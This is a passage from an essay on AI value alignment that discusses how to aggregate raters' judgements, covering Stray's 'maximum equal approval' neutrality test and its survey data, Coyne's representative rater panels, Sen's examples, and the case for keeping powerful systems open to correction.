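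The relief case is also like this. If the utilitarian insists on B and the defender of common sense insists on A, a rule requiring unanimity would leave the money unspent. The named child would die and each child abroad would keep a 10% risk. The total would be 720 expected years (20 × 36), compared with 760 under A and 800 under B. This result is worse than either proposal for at least one child and better for nobody. Majority voting avoids the deadlock, but the choice of members may then decide the result.

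Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a test based on the judgments of people who disagree. On a controversial question, an assistant should give the answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. He calls this "maximum equal approval". People can approve of an answer without agreeing with each other or wanting that particular answer.

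Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, give a formal version. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' average approval of an answer y, from 0 to 1. An answer belongs to the Pareto frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

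y* = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The frontier matters because the gap between two sides' ratings can be zero when both are unhappy. For example, if an assistant refused to discuss the relief budget, each side might rate the refusal 0.3. An answer that explained both options fairly and got 0.65 from each side would be better for both, so the refusal isn't on the frontier.

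Stray and colleagues tested the idea with 7,434 people in the United States and 20 disputed policies, such as gun control and abortion. Participants stated their own position on an issue, read one answer and rated how much they approved of it. The table shows average approval for four kinds of answer from the same language model.

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
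|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| The model's default answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| A short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that took its side. Out of eight kinds of answer, including the defaults of four other models, the balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other did so on more than 15%. Some of the drops in approval were large, though. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin".

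This is good evidence that people can share a standard for answers while disagreeing about the issue itself. It doesn't show that the balanced answer is correct, and Stray doesn't claim that it is. He bases the method on equal respect for the people who hold the opinions, which is also a value, but one that people on opposite sides of most disputes have reason to accept.

Somebody must also decide what the sides are. Stray and colleagues chose the 20 issues and a survey question to divide people into two camps on each. Stray says that deciding which groups are significant is perhaps the most challenging part of the method. He would include positions that many people hold and perhaps those that are consequential for many people, but he thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups. In the relief case, a developer who surveyed only the town could achieve maximum equal approval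 among its loyalists and utilitarians without ever asking the families abroad.

The method also works best when an answer can describe the disagreement without resolving it. A fair account of both options might win broad approval, but the official still has to decide how to spend a single budget.

### Authority without better insight

Under Coyne's authority model, a representative group could settle such a choice by voting 55 to 45 for B. The losing side could accept the result while still thinking it wrong, as it would with an election.

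One objection is that the raters' independence looks doubtful, because a company designs the task, pays them and decides how to count their answers. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then keep them at arm's length, and that companies can do something similar. This reply is reasonable as long as the company accepts results it dislikes, rather than changing the question whenever it dislikes the raters' answer, which would make them only advisers.

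Coyne also thinks the raters' discretion probably has limits. Even a perfectly representative group couldn't make it acceptable to hide a medicine's side effects from the patients taking it. Someone has to set those limits in advance, and a vote by the same group wouldn't be enough to justify them.

Fair selection avoids the dispute over which judge sees most clearly, but the developer must still choose the population to select from. A random sample of the town has some claim to decide how the town spends its own money, and much less to decide how an assistant with users in a hundred countries should advise every relief fund. The developer could instead sample from everyone the system affects. Working out who that includes raises Sen's problem of membership again, and the children abroad are affected but too young to serve.

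### A privileged standpoint or a better one

These replies are stronger if the aim is to improve on the ratings a developer already has than if it is to define a standpoint with authority over everyone. Improvement is much easier to justify, because someone can judge that one set of ratings is better than another without knowing what the best possible ratings would be.

Sen made a similar point about justice. As Bréban and Gilardone explain, he thought a theory should compare the options people actually have and didn't need to describe a perfectly just society. People can recognise that it is unjust for women to do most of the housework before they agree on what a perfectly equal world would look like.

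A standpoint can be better by a particular rater's own standards. Ruth wants to know the real risk to the children abroad, so correcting her figures improves her judgement in a way she would welcome. She may also want to hear from their families, or to check whether a photograph influenced her too much. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps of this kind, with each improved version of a person approving the next. People can agree fairly easily on the early steps, which remove obvious errors, but later ones would depend more on judgements about what sort of person to become.

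Making Ruth impartial is a different kind of change. If she understands everything and still thinks a town may put its own children first, a developer who trains her out of this view, or discards her ratings because of it, can't say the change is better by her standards. The developer would need to show that an impartial standpoint has authority over hers, which the argument makes very difficult.

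Most training doesn't require a privileged standpoint. A personal assistant that affects only its user can follow that user's informed judgement, and Dale and Saad see nothing wrong with such a system following one person's preferences. A shared assistant has to serve people whose informed judgements conflict, so it needs a rule for combining their views as well as improvements to each rater's judgement. The developer can defend that rule as fair to the people involved without claiming that it reveals what an ideal judge would think.

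Sen's example shows why the rule is needed even among reasonable people. Three children want the same flute. Anna is the only one who can play it, Bob is poor and has no other toys, and Carla made it. Each appeals to a principle that an impartial person could accept. More information about flutes wouldn't produce agreement, but a parent can still make a fair decision and explain it to all three.

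A privileged standpoint is needed most when a system could shape humanity's whole future, as in Yudkowsky's proposal for coherent extrapolated volition. Dale and Saad argue that such a system shouldn't depend on any one person's preferences. Slightly better-informed raters wouldn't be a sufficient safeguard, because people might never get another chance to correct the system's initial values. Yet nobody can test in this case whether different ways of idealising people would converge. Without a standpoint that everyone has reason to obey, the main alternative is to keep such decisions open to correction, including by people the original designers left out.
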